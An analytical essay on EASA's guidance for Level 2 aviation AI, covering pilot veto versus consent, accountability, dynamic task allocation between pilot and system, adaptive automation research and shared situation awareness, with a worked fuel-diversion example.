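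Requiring a pilot's approval and allowing a veto lead to different outcomes when the pilot is distracted. If the pilot doesn't respond, a system that asks whether to extend the flaps leaves them where they are, while one that announces it will extend them in five seconds goes ahead. Human-factors researchers call the first design "management by consent" and the second "management by exception". EASA accepts a veto for Level 2A in general. HF-04 requires consent only where an existing procedure calls for validation.

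EASA states the 2A veto in the anticipated means of compliance for HF-04, which is an odd place for it because EASA describes the objectives in that section as applicable to 2B. A manufacturer of a 2A system could skip the whole section and miss the clearest account of what its system must let the pilot do. The veto would make more sense as a separate objective for 2A, with a requirement to show how long the end user has to use it.

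EASA's ethics objective ET-02 could supply such a test. It concerns overreliance, which EASA distinguishes from acceptable reliance by whether the end user can still oversee the system. Tests of the system should verify that end users can do so. An applicant could satisfy this for the landing case by giving pilots some wrong decisions in a simulator, without warning, and measuring how many they reject before the flare. EASA does not specify a pass rate or a time limit.

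None of the four grades covers a system that overrules a person. In HF-07, EASA expects a 2B system to detect poor decisions by the end user when time is short, and to respond by alerting and assisting rather than taking over. EASA goes further in describing Proxima, an imaginary virtual co-pilot that monitors the aircraft's position and the crew's communications, can detect that the pilot is incapacitated, and can "intervene where appropriate". A system that could act only until the pilot objected would be little use if a confused pilot kept objecting. Existing fly-by-wire aircraft have a limited version of this power. In normal operation, an Airbus flight control computer prevents the pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall. Engineers set those limits in advance, whereas a virtual co-pilot would have to judge whether the person in command was still fit to command.

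### How well people overrule automation in time

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall, and a faulty reading could trigger it at the wrong moment. MCAS contained no machine learning. Pilots could stop it with two switches, so it met the requirement that a person can intervene. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The crew of the second aircraft used the switches but then could not move the trim by hand.

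The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that federal guidance assumed a pilot would respond to the condition within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. One run by one pilot is weak evidence of the average response time, but it is enough to show that an override can fail to work in the time available even when a professional knows how to use it.

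In research on cars, Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Takeover time doesn't show how well someone takes over, so a pilot at 200 feet has plenty of time by this measure but may still take over badly. In *"Take Over!"*, a driving simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers warned five seconds before they reached an obstacle reacted faster but generally worse than those warned seven seconds before.

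Drivers in take-over studies also tend to have a big advantage because the car alerts them to take over. A pilot checking a 2A system's decision to land gets no such alert when the system is wrong but has high confidence. The pilot must first notice the error, which may take far longer than reacting to it. The take-over figures are more relevant to Level 3A, where the person waits for an alert.

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter studied the checking task more directly. In *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), they asked airline pilots to review proposed changes to a flight and decide whether to accept them. The pilots often accepted proposals that contained conflicts, including cases where the automation would not do what they expected. Asking for consent is a stronger safeguard than the veto that EASA accepts at 2A, and it gave the pilots full formal control over each decision,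 but it did not ensure that they understood what they were approving.

Monitoring traffic also seems to be harder than controlling it. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers in a simulator for *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001). In heavy traffic, the controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it. A Level 2 system moves its end user towards monitoring, so it may weaken the skill the user needs to override it.

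People who notice a problem may still let a landing continue. Airlines set limits for speed, descent rate and configuration on approach, and generally require a go-around when an aircraft is outside them near the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reported that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Most crews that continue land safely, which is part of the problem because each safe landing makes the next decision to continue seem reasonable.

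These crews had full authority and, in many cases, instruments that plainly showed the problem. There is little reason to expect crews to go around more readily when a system has just rated the landing as acceptable. A system that applied the limits strictly might do better, which is a fair argument for automating the decision. But the crews' record is also a reason not to count the pilot's veto as strong protection when the system wrongly continues a landing.

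None of these studies tested a machine-learning system built to EASA's 2A objectives, and better displays could improve the results. Even so, they all show that people can usually operate an override quickly enough but are much less reliable at recognising that they need to.

EASA now takes a similar view. In its September 2026 conference paper, the agency says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In the landing example, answering that question would require measuring the rate of correct vetoes.

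### Who answers for the outcome

EASA's view that Level 2 leaves accountability as it is today has some support in European law. Under the standardised rules of the air, a pilot-in-command is responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not", and has final authority over it. So a captain is already answerable for the flight when the autopilot or the first officer is flying.

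EASA's ethics guidance covers auditability and risk management, and EASA says that other questions of accountability fall outside its remit. As a certification agency, it does not decide whether a prosecutor charges a pilot or whether an airline can recover its losses from a manufacturer. The word "unaffected" describes only the assumption behind EASA's technical objectives, which courts need not share.

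The comparison with a first officer is also limited because a first officer holds a licence, has their own duties and can explain a decision to investigators. The captain is in charge but does not carry all the responsibility. If a virtual co-pilot replaces the first officer, the first officer's share of responsibility has to go to someone else, possibly the captain, the airline or the manufacturer. Saying that nothing has changed makes the captain the most likely to receive it.

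Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the risk that a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of the paper's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its crew lost control of the aircraft.

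The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a related objection in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what purpose that person should serve. Possible purposes include correcting the system's errors and giving the law someone to hold responsible. A pilot with 1.6 seconds to veto a landing can be held responsible for an error but can do little to correct it.

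The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a policy that automated tools must leave controllers able to intervene in time when a situation goes beyond what the designers provided for. It also wants the legal aspects of controllers' responsibilities to be clearly identified when they work with automated systems, which a general statement that accountability is unchanged does not do.

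Air traffic control also has a precedent for moving responsibility along with authority. When two aircraft get dangerously close, an onboard collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they must follow it even if a controller has instructed otherwise. Under international procedures, once an aircraft departs from its clearance to follow such an instruction, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft affected. The rationale is that controllers cannot answer for a manoeuvre they did not order and must not countermand. A similar rule could in principle cover some decisions by a 2B system.

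Keeping the pilot fully accountable is easier to justify at Level 2A than at 2B, provided that the pilot really can check each decision. At 2B, EASA reduces the end user's authority to "partial" but keeps them fully accountable, so the pilot answers for some decisions that, by EASA's own definition, they were not in a position to cross-check. In a summary of Proposed Issue 03, the essayist mefby calls the human at 2B "predominantly" responsible. The word may be mefby's own, but if it reflects the draft, EASA has begun to accept that someone else carries part of the responsibility.

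EU law on reporting aviation incidents protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", except for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Applying that standard to a missed veto would require a detailed record. Under objective EXP-09, EASA expects the system to record the data needed to explain afterwards how it behaved and interacted with the end user. For a dispute over a landing, the most useful data would be when the system displayed its decision, what else it was showing the pilot, and how many seconds the pilot had left to veto it.

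## Task allocation: fixed and changing divisions of work

A pilot can veto a decision in time only if they know which tasks the system is doing. Knowing this is harder at Level 2B, where tasks can shift between pilot and system during the flight, than at Level 2A, where designers set the division of work in advance.

### Goals, tasks, schemes and patterns

In Issue 02, EASA divides work into goals, high-level tasks and tasks. A goal is a "predefined higher-level purpose", such as managing the flight profile. A high-level task, such as descending the aircraft, is a cluster of tasks that contributes to the goal. A task is a discrete and complete activity within the cluster, such as setting the throttles.

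An allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that either the end user or the system could hold. An allocation pattern is the set that the system holds at a particular time. EASA illustrates both with a system that manages an aircraft's altitude:

| Term | In the altitude example |
|---|---|
| Scheme | Moving the horizontal control surfaces, moving the flaps, setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot, setting thrust |
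| Pattern in cruise | Monitoring and managing speed to maintain altitude |
| Pattern in the initial climb | Controlling flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed |

The task allocation pattern is predefined at Level 2A and dynamic at Level 2B. The scheme is fixed at both levels, so even a 2B system cannot take on a task during flight if its designers left it out. Even a very busy pilot could not ask the altitude system to manage the fuel.

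EASA adds that a task can belong to the end user or the system, but never to both at once. A task can move from one to the other, and each can hold several tasks at the same time. The rule prevents the pilot and the system from working the same throttles against each other. But it needs a careful definition of "task", because the pilot at Level 2 has to oversee speed even while the system controls it. Controlling speed and overseeing it must therefore count as separate tasks.

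A dynamic pattern also gives the applicant much more to check. If either member can do each of six tasks, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns. In each pattern, any of the six tasks could be handed over next, which makes 384 possible single-task handovers. A 2A version with one pattern for each of five flight phases has five patterns and, on a normal flight, four changes. Designers of a 2B system can rule out combinations that make no sense, but EASA expects them to ensure that the system has the data it needs for every remaining pattern.

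### How a task changes hands

Objective HF-09 is that the applicant should design the system to "modify and/or to accept the modification of" the allocation pattern. A handover under this objective would go roughly as follows:

1. The pilot or the system starts the change. The words "and/or" seem to allow a system that only responds to the pilot, as well as one that moves tasks itself.
2. The other member responds. If the pilot started the change, the system accepts it. If the system started it, EASA does not require the pilot's consent, only that both members "stay in the loop of decisions" and can react.
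3. The task moves. Since it can have only one holder, there has to be a definite moment at which one member stops and the other starts.
4. Both members keep track of the new division. EASA expects each to know how aware the other is of the situation.

EASA distinguishes between macro and micro adjustments to the division of work. In its macro example, the pilot tells the system to take over communication for the rest of the flight. In its micro example, a pilot who is busy on the radio asks the system to perform a check.

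The macro change is harder to design. A check ends by itself, but a system that handles the radio for three hours may receive a garbled message or an unfamiliar request, and HF-09 has no rule for giving the task back. The objective also describes changes as "instantaneous/short-term", an odd term for an arrangement that lasts until landing, though it may refer to how soon the change takes effect.

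The micro change raises the opposite doubt, because asking a system to run a check is hard to distinguish from commanding it. A 2A assistant could run the same check when the pilot pressed a button. The request looks like a change of allocation only if the pilot would otherwise have done the check.

In both examples, the pilot starts the change, and work moves from the pilot to the system. EASA gives no example of a system that takes a task on its own initiative or hands one back. Consent seems most important when the system takes a task the pilot is already doing. Without it, a pilot halfway through a radio call would have to stop talking, or both would transmit at once.

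### When is a pattern dynamic?

The altitude system changes its pattern between climb and cruise, but its designers could have specified both patterns and the switch between them years earlier. Such a pattern is predefined, even though it changes in operation. Something other than change must therefore make a pattern dynamic. Five handovers help to test the possibilities:

| Handover | What starts it | Can the crew predict when? | Can the other member refuse? |
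|---|---|---|---|
| The system takes the flaps when the climb begins | The flight phase | Yes | No |
| The system takes the radio when a measure of the pilot's workload passes a threshold | A rule that the designers wrote | No | No |
| The system offers to take the radio | The system | No | Yes |
| The pilot gives the system the radio | The pilot | Yes | Possibly, if the system cannot do the job |
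| The pilot overrides the system and takes the throttles | The pilot | Yes | No |

The pilot can override the system at both levels. Because only one party holds a task at a time, a pilot who takes the throttles also takes over the task. The pilot can therefore change the division of work at any time, even at 2A. EASA presumably treats overrides as exceptions to the predefined division, since otherwise no 2A system could have one.

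A negotiation test would fit EASA's emphasis on communication in collaboration, but the workload threshold is a problem for it. The test would place the system that offers to take the radio in 2B and the one that takes the flaps in 2A. It would count the workload threshold as predefined, because the designers wrote the rule in advance and nobody negotiates. Yet EASA lists "context-sensitive task allocation" under HF-09, an objective for 2B. The test would also exempt the most surprising system in the table from the objective meant to keep both members aware of who is doing what.

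Timing is a better test of whether a pattern is predefined or dynamic. A pattern is predefined if the crew can tell from the flight plan and procedures when a task will move, so that they can prepare for it, and dynamic if the timing depends on an assessment the system makes during the flight. By this test, the workload threshold is dynamic, and negotiation is one way to make a dynamic pattern safe. The test still needs an exception for failures, because ordinary autopilots already hand control back without warning when they lose a sensor.

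EASA's later drafts may not settle the question. 120magl's summary of NPA 2025-07 lists enabling "dynamic task allocation" among the requirements for human-centred design (DS.AI.170), without restricting it to 2B. If the requirement applied to every Level 2 system, it would remove one of the differences between 2A and 2B, so the draft probably limits it by level. The account of Proposed Issue 03 by mefby describes collaboration as having a shared goal, shared awareness and communication. It doesn't mention moving tasks between the human and the AI, but it is an essay for non-experts and could easily have left that out.

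### Speed and attitude in a descent

EASA's example of collaboration seems to have a fixed division of work. During a descent, the system manages speed using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim and "does not interfere with the management of the throttles". The example doesn't require either member to hand over a task.

The two jobs nevertheless affect each other. On a descending path, gravity accelerates the aircraft along the path by g × sin θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and θ is the angle of descent. If the pilot steepens the path from 3 to 4 degrees, the extra acceleration is:

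9.81 × (sin 4° − sin 3°) ≈ 0.17 metres per second squared

That is about 0.33 knots a second, or 20 knots in a minute if thrust and drag stay unchanged. In practice, drag would grow with speed and slow the gain, but an aircraft flying 10 knots below a speed limit would reach it in little more than 30 seconds.

The system has to respond by reducing thrust or extending the airbrakes. Airliners often descend with their engines already at or near idle, which leaves only the airbrakes. On most airliners these are wing panels that also reduce lift, so extending them steepens the path unless the pilot raises the nose. The pilot and the system therefore alter each other's tasks with every change of path, even if the pilot never touches the throttles.

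Pilots can already divide work this way without AI, by flying by hand while an autothrottle holds speed. After the climb, however, Boeing's 737 training manual recommends using the autothrottle only when the autopilot is also engaged.

The example can fairly be read as one moment of a collaboration in which the pair might divide the work differently on the next descent. On that reading, nobody could tell from watching a single descent whether the system was 2A or 2B. The example is a better argument for communication, which the two members would need even if they never exchanged a task.

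### From Fitts's list to interdependence

The traditional way to divide work between people and machines is to ask which is better at each part. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, that listed what people and machines each did best. According to the list, people were better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines at responding quickly, applying force precisely, calculating and doing repetitive work. CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation*, a report on the EU project SafeTeam, traces the project's roots to this work.

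Fitts's list gives a sensible answer for the descent, since holding a speed is repetitive and needs quick corrections. But it treats speed and attitude as separate items, so it doesn't help with the 20 knots. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a broader objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), a title they chose to mock lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that giving a task to a machine changes the work left for people, often by adding new coordination.

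Matthew Johnson and colleagues start from that coordination in *Coactive Design* (2014). For each task, their method asks designers who could perform it and who could help the performer, and then what each would need from the other. They group those needs under three headings, which apply to the descent as follows:

- **Observability:** the pilot can see that the engines are at idle, and the system has access to the path that the pilot intends to fly.
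- **Predictability:** the pilot can see that the aircraft will reach its speed limit in 30 seconds if the path stays this steep.
- **Directability:** the pilot can tell the system to use the airbrakes, and the system can ask for a shallower path.

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) sets out a three-phase procedure for designers with little human-factors training. They break the existing job into subtasks, allocate functions between person and machine, and then assess the risks of the result.

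The interdependence approach does not match EASA's categories. A fixed division between closely linked tasks, such as controlling speed and attitude, may need more communication than a changing division between unrelated ones. EASA treats communication as paramount only for 2B, so a 2A applicant who split speed and attitude between pilot and system during a descent would face weaker communication expectations, even though the work needs constant coordination.

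### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Human-factors researchers call automation adaptive when the machine reallocates tasks and adaptable when the person does. HF-09 allows both.

Adaptive automation was originally meant to relieve boredom as much as overload. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, people who only monitored an automated task quickly became worse at it, so researchers proposed giving them small manual tasks from time to time. This moves work from the machine to the person, the opposite of EASA's two examples.

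*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a research review, cites a 2022 summary of experiments by Calhoun, which suggests that people tend to prefer adaptable automation, where they change the division of work themselves, to adaptive automation, where the system changes it. But choosing takes effort. In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*, by Nathan Bailey and colleagues (2006), participants who switched a tracking task between manual and automatic themselves reported more workload, and did worse on a second task, than participants whose brain signals triggered the switch. The two groups were in separate experiments, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

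In *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Brian Kidwell and colleagues (2012) likewise found that people who set the level of automation themselves had a higher workload, but they were better at noticing changes and more confident in their decisions. A pilot would face the extra workload when they had the least attention to spare, because that is when they would need to hand over the radio.

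As a compromise, the machine can point out a workload imbalance and let the people decide whether to share tasks. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) tested this with crews of two human pilots in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*. A display showed the pilots how their workloads compared and recommended sharing tasks, and the pilots chose whether to do so. Crews with the display spent less time with unbalanced workloads, and their performance on other tasks did not suffer. The experimenters set the workloads, so the display always had correct information. A real system would have to estimate each pilot's workload and might get it wrong.

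Frequent proposals can also be a burden. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which one person supervised a network of unmanned vehicles while an automated planner revised their plans at three rates. Rapid revision raised the operator's workload and made the whole system perform worse. A virtual co-pilot that proposed a better division of tasks every minute could have the same effect, even if each proposal was reasonable.

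### Giving work back

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether temporarily returning an automated task to manual control improves poor monitoring. In three 30-minute sessions of a simplified flight simulation, participants monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. One group took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. Another group did so only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. After the manual period, both groups detected significantly more automation failures.

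The first group's handover followed a timetable, which an applicant could specify in advance for a 2A system. Some of the benefit of reallocating tasks may therefore be available without a dynamic allocation pattern.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a system that determined when to return work to air traffic controllers. Fourteen professional controllers from Italy each handled two simulated 45-minute periods of traffic based on Munich airport. In one, automation stayed at its highest level and the controller mostly watched. In the other, the system estimated the controller's vigilance from electrical brain activity (EEG) and every five minutes set automation to high or low. When vigilance was low, it set automation to low, which gave the controller more manual work.

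On an index from 0 to 1, average vigilance rose from 0.42 with fixed automation to 0.51 with adaptive automation. The share of time that the system classed as low vigilance fell from 60% (about 27 minutes) to 39% (under 18 minutes). Di Flumeri and colleagues report that eye-tracking, performance and questionnaire data also supported the adaptive version.

It is less clear that moving tasks caused the improvement, because the low level also highlighted aircraft that the controller had not looked at, enlarged the sector and put questions about the traffic on the screen, any of which could make someone more alert. The experiment also had no condition in which the level changed at random, so it could not separate the effect of good timing from the effect of variety. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a trial with that control, which compared adaptive guidance, random guidance and a baseline for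 eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. However, that system changed its guidance and did not take over any of the pilots' tasks.

The controller experiment also illustrates a danger in handing work back. At the high level, the automation solved predicted conflicts between aircraft, while at the low level it highlighted conflicts predicted within 60 seconds and left the controller to act. The system therefore gave controllers urgent work just after classifying them as inattentive. It would be safer to return routine jobs first, such as accepting aircraft into the sector, and keep conflict resolution automated until the controller's vigilance recovered.

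### Taking work away

The more familiar use of adaptive automation is to help someone who is overloaded. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested this with twelve student controllers near the end of their training in Toulouse. Each worked through two 15-minute scenarios that went from easy to hard. In one, extra help appeared whenever an EEG measure of workload passed a threshold set for that student.

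With the help available, students finished their interactions with the display faster (p = 0.045), and the brain measure of workload was lower during the hard period (p = 0.04). Their own ratings of workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), though they rated each scenario as a whole, including the easy part.

The help changed only the display. It filtered out less critical alerts, made conflict warnings more noticeable, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and hid traffic irrelevant to the sector. No task moved from the student to the machine, so in EASA's terms the allocation pattern stayed the same, although Aricò and colleagues call this adaptive automation. The result is more direct evidence for adaptive displays than for HF-09.

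The trigger's accuracy matters more when tasks are reassigned between human and system. A needless highlight on a radar screen does little harm, but if a system took over the radio at the wrong moment, the pilot could miss a clearance. In calibration, the workload measure distinguished easy from hard periods correctly about 75% of the time, and a pilot could hardly rely on a system that misjudged their workload a quarter of the time.

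Some kinds of work also seem easier to pass between human and machine than others. In *Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions* (2005), David Kaber and colleagues applied adaptive automation to different stages of a simulated air traffic task. People adapted better when the automation took over and handed back the execution of actions than when it did so with analysis or decisions. A pilot who takes back the flaps can see their position, but one who takes back a half-finished diversion plan has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. EASA's rule that each task should be "discrete and complete" is easier to meet for setting flaps than for planning a diversion.

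### Noticing that a task has moved

A handover can fail even if the right team member gets the task, because the other member may not notice the change. Pilots have had this problem with ordinary autopilots, whose modes determine what the automation controls and what is left to the crew. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). The pilots often failed to check that the mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Some looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

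These pilots were experienced and had trained to use a fixed set of modes. A 2B system with 64 patterns would give them more to track, and a task could go undone if the pilot thought the system was doing it while the system had assigned it to the pilot. Two pilots guard against this with a spoken handover. HF-09 calls for mutual awareness but not for such an exchange, so a system could reassign a task and notify the pilot only by changing a label on a display.

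## Shared situation awareness and how the system argues its case

Situation awareness is the running understanding of events that a person needs to act well. A pilot who hasn't noticed that a task has been reassigned lacks part of it. EASA treats shared situation awareness as a characteristic of Level 2B. It also expects a 2B system to object, and give reasons, when its data suggest that the pilot's plan is poor.

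### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, gave the most widely used account of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She divided it into three levels, which have nothing to do with EASA's AI levels:

- **Perception:** a pilot reads that the aircraft has 4,600 kg of fuel.
- **Comprehension:** the pilot works out that this is enough to wait half an hour and still reach another airport.
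- **Projection:** the pilot foresees that a storm will close that airport before the aircraft gets there.

Most failures of situation awareness seem to occur at the lowest level, perception. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley classified the awareness errors in a set of aviation incident reports and found that about three-quarters were failures to perceive information. The true share could be lower, because people may find it easier to report a missed reading than a wrong judgement. Even so, the finding is a good reason to want a machine that scans continuously.

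EASA uses a separate term for the machine, "situation representation", to avoid personifying it. This representation closely follows Endsley's levels, as the system collects data, processes them and extrapolates to the near future. However, EASA also attributes situation awareness to the system in its guidance to both HF-03 and HF-09.

Researchers disagree about whether equipment can be part of situation awareness. In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), Neville Stanton and colleagues treated awareness as spread across people and the instruments they use. Endsley objected in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that a display contains information without being aware of it, and EASA's vocabulary fits her view.

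Stanton and colleagues also argued, more plausibly, that people with different jobs need compatible pictures of the situation rather than identical ones. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026), a paper on theories of team awareness, similarly holds that how much team members must share depends on how interdependent their tasks are. For example, two pilots both need to know the fuel state, but only one needs to know how far through the checklist they are.

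### Building and sharing the picture

Under HF-01, the system should build its own situation representation. EASA expects it to have access to the relevant data for long enough to form an accurate picture, and enough computing power to process the data as quickly as the end user needs. A fuel leak, for example, can be detected only from a series of fuel readings over time.

Under HF-02, the system should reinforce the end user's awareness. A machine can monitor far more parameters than a pilot can, but the pilot doesn't need them all. The system should select information that suits the phase of flight, the pilot's current tasks and any requests the pilot has made.

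Some experimental evidence supports this restraint. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), people worked with a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft, and some of them received explanations of how the robot chose its actions. The explanations improved situation awareness. They also helped novices perform better, but experts performed worse, apparently because the distraction of attending to the explanations outweighed the benefit. Airline pilots are also experts, so explanations may affect them similarly, though a building task in a game is very different from flying an aircraft.

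Under HF-03, the system should "enable and support" shared situation awareness, in which the pilot and the system gather, exchange and interpret information until they have a common picture. According to *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019), each member must work out what the others need to know, which requires working out what they intend to do. For example, a system that monitors the fuel but has no record of the pilot's plan cannot determine whether a change in fuel matters.

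EASA adds that the shared awareness should reflect the end user's awareness, and that the system should be able to modify its own understanding of the situation at the end user's request. Read literally, these two provisions could defeat the objectives that follow, because a system can detect a bad plan only if its understanding differs from the pilot's in some way. If the pilot is wrong about the weather and the system adopts the pilot's version, it loses the evidence it needs to object. A safer design would store the pilot's correction beside the system's own estimate and display any difference that affects the plan.

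### Four objectives for disagreement

| Objective | When it applies | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| HF-05 | Complex situations in normal operations | Identify a suboptimal strategy, argue for a better one, and act on a rejection |
| HF-06 | Complex situations in abnormal operations | Identify the problem, explain its cause and consequences, propose a remedy, and act on the end user's arguments |
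| HF-07 | Time-critical situations | Detect poor decision-making, alert the end user and assist |
| HF-08 | No particular situation | Propose alternatives and support its positions |

HF-05 addresses "cognitive tunnelling", in which a person under heavy workload fixes on one solution and stops considering others. The system should predict the outcome of the pilot's actions and compare it with the alternatives, using measures such as time, workload and distance flown. EASA does not say how to weigh these measures against each other. A longer route may mean less work for the pilot, so whether a plan counts as suboptimal depends partly on the weights the designers chose.

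The anticipated means of compliance for HF-06 mostly concern faults in the AI-based system, although HF-06 itself reads as if it were about diagnosing the aircraft. The system should be able to detect whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. In EASA's example, a system that gives clearances to aircraft by voice should detect that its transmitter has failed and that nobody is receiving the clearances. The best remedy may be to take the system out of service, in which case it should tell the end user what they will lose.

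For HF-07, EASA says that a decision can only be judged by the information available to the person who made it. A system with more data than the pilot will therefore rate some decisions as poor even though they were reasonable given what the pilot knew. In those cases, the pilot mainly needs the missing fact.

EASA suggests that the system could recognise hurried decisions from stress in the pilot's voice. Papenfuß, Bruder and Rankova, in *Concept for a Future Digital Co-Pilot from a Teamwork Perspective*, note that people in aviation teams also monitor their partners for signs such as sounding stressed. But stress is weak evidence about the quality of a decision, because pilots can make good decisions when frightened and bad ones when calm.

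Pilots may also resist the monitoring. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper from the European and international pilots' associations, calls for great caution with eye tracking, heart-rate monitoring and recordings of brain activity. The associations want voluntary participation and a ban on using the data for surveillance or punishment. Measuring stress from the voice raises the same concerns, and if a pilot opted out, the system would lose one of its cues.

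Under HF-08, the pilot and the system can either work out a solution together or work separately and then compare answers. A pilot who has already formed a view is less likely to adopt the system's answer simply because it came first, an advantage of working separately that EASA doesn't mention.

### One diversion, from objection to landing

In an invented example, an airliner is circling near its destination, where a thunderstorm has closed the runway. It has 4,600 kg of fuel, burns 40 kg a minute and must land with 1,200 kg in reserve. One alternative airport, North, is 35 minutes away, and another, South, is 50 minutes away. The longest that the aircraft can wait before leaving for each is:

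North: (4,600 − 1,200 − 35 × 40) ÷ 40 = 50 minutes

South: (4,600 − 1,200 − 50 × 40) ÷ 40 = 35 minutes

The pilot plans to wait 30 minutes and then go to North if the storm hasn't cleared. With a system that met EASA's objectives, the exchange might go like this:

1. The system combines the fuel, the forecast and the pilot's plan (HF-01). The forecast has the storm reaching North in 45 minutes, but under the plan the aircraft would arrive there in 65.
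2. The system points out the conflict and proposes leaving for North at once, to land ten minutes ahead of the storm (HF-05). It shows the forecast and the arrival times as its reasons.
3. The pilot rejects the proposal. A controller has just said over the radio that North has no room for more aircraft.
4. The system marks North as unavailable (HF-03). It then checks its airport data and finds that they stopped updating 20 minutes ago. It reports the fault, and warns that its information about South may also be out of date (HF-06).
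5. Without North, the pilot's 30-minute wait would leave only five minutes to spare. The system proposes leaving for South at minute 20 and shows the fuel calculation (HF-08). The pilot confirms with the controller that South is open, and agrees.
6. At minute 25, the pilot is talking to the cabin crew and the aircraft is still circling. The system alerts the pilot that ten minutes remain (HF-07). The pilot turns towards South at minute 27 and lands with 1,520 kg, which is 320 kg above the reserve.

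The rejection was the most useful moment in the exchange because the pilot gave a reason. If the pilot had only said no, the system would still have listed North as open and might have proposed it again ten minutes later. EASA expects the system to "process and act upon" a rejection but doesn't say whether it should ask why, try again or drop the subject. Asking takes some of the pilot's attention, but here the answer exposed a fault that neither had noticed.

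The pilot's reason could also have been wrong. If the controller had been talking about a different airport, the system would have discarded a good option at the pilot's request. A display that read "North: closed according to pilot, open according to data" would have given the pilot a chance to catch the mistake.

The system in this example never decides or acts on its own. It supports decisions while the pilot keeps full authority, so it is Level 1B under EASA's classification table. But EASA applies the objectives this system meets only to Level 2B. A manufacturer could therefore build a system that argues with the pilot throughout the flight without having to meet any of these objectives, as long as the system never acted on its own conclusions.

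A good argument can also lead people to accept a wrong recommendation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on text-classification and reasoning questions, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A pilot who received a persuasive argument for North at step 2 might have accepted it before remembering what the controller had said.

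### Whether cooperation can do without a shared picture

Under EASA's definitions, a 2A system doesn't need shared situation awareness. But in the guidance to HF-27, an objective on errors in human-AI teamwork, EASA expects applicants to show through user trials that the system's situation representation is "representative of the situation awareness of the end user". EASA applies this expectation to the system "irrespective of its AI Level [2A or 2B]".

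The two passages are compatible if matching situation awareness is different from sharing it. A 2A system that extends the flaps on approach must identify the same phase of flight as the pilot does, or it will act at the wrong moment. It can do so from its own sensors, without exchanging anything with the pilot. On this reading, a 2A applicant has to show before approval that the system's understanding of the situation matches the pilot's, while a 2B system must also be able to resolve a mismatch in flight.

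This makes the line between 2A and 2B clearer but leaves a gap in 2A. Trials cover the situations the applicant thought of. If the pilot's and the system's pictures diverge in some other situation, the pilot of a 2A system can veto the resulting action but may be unable to correct the error in the system's picture that led to it, so the system may propose the same action again. HF-27 also assumes that a 2A system has a situation representation to test, but HF-01, the objective to build one, is in the section that EASA addresses to 2B.

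Third-party summaries of the later drafts differ. 120magl lists support for shared awareness among the requirements of NPA 2025-07 without limiting it to 2B, while mefby still describes it as a feature of collaboration only.

### Measuring what two members know

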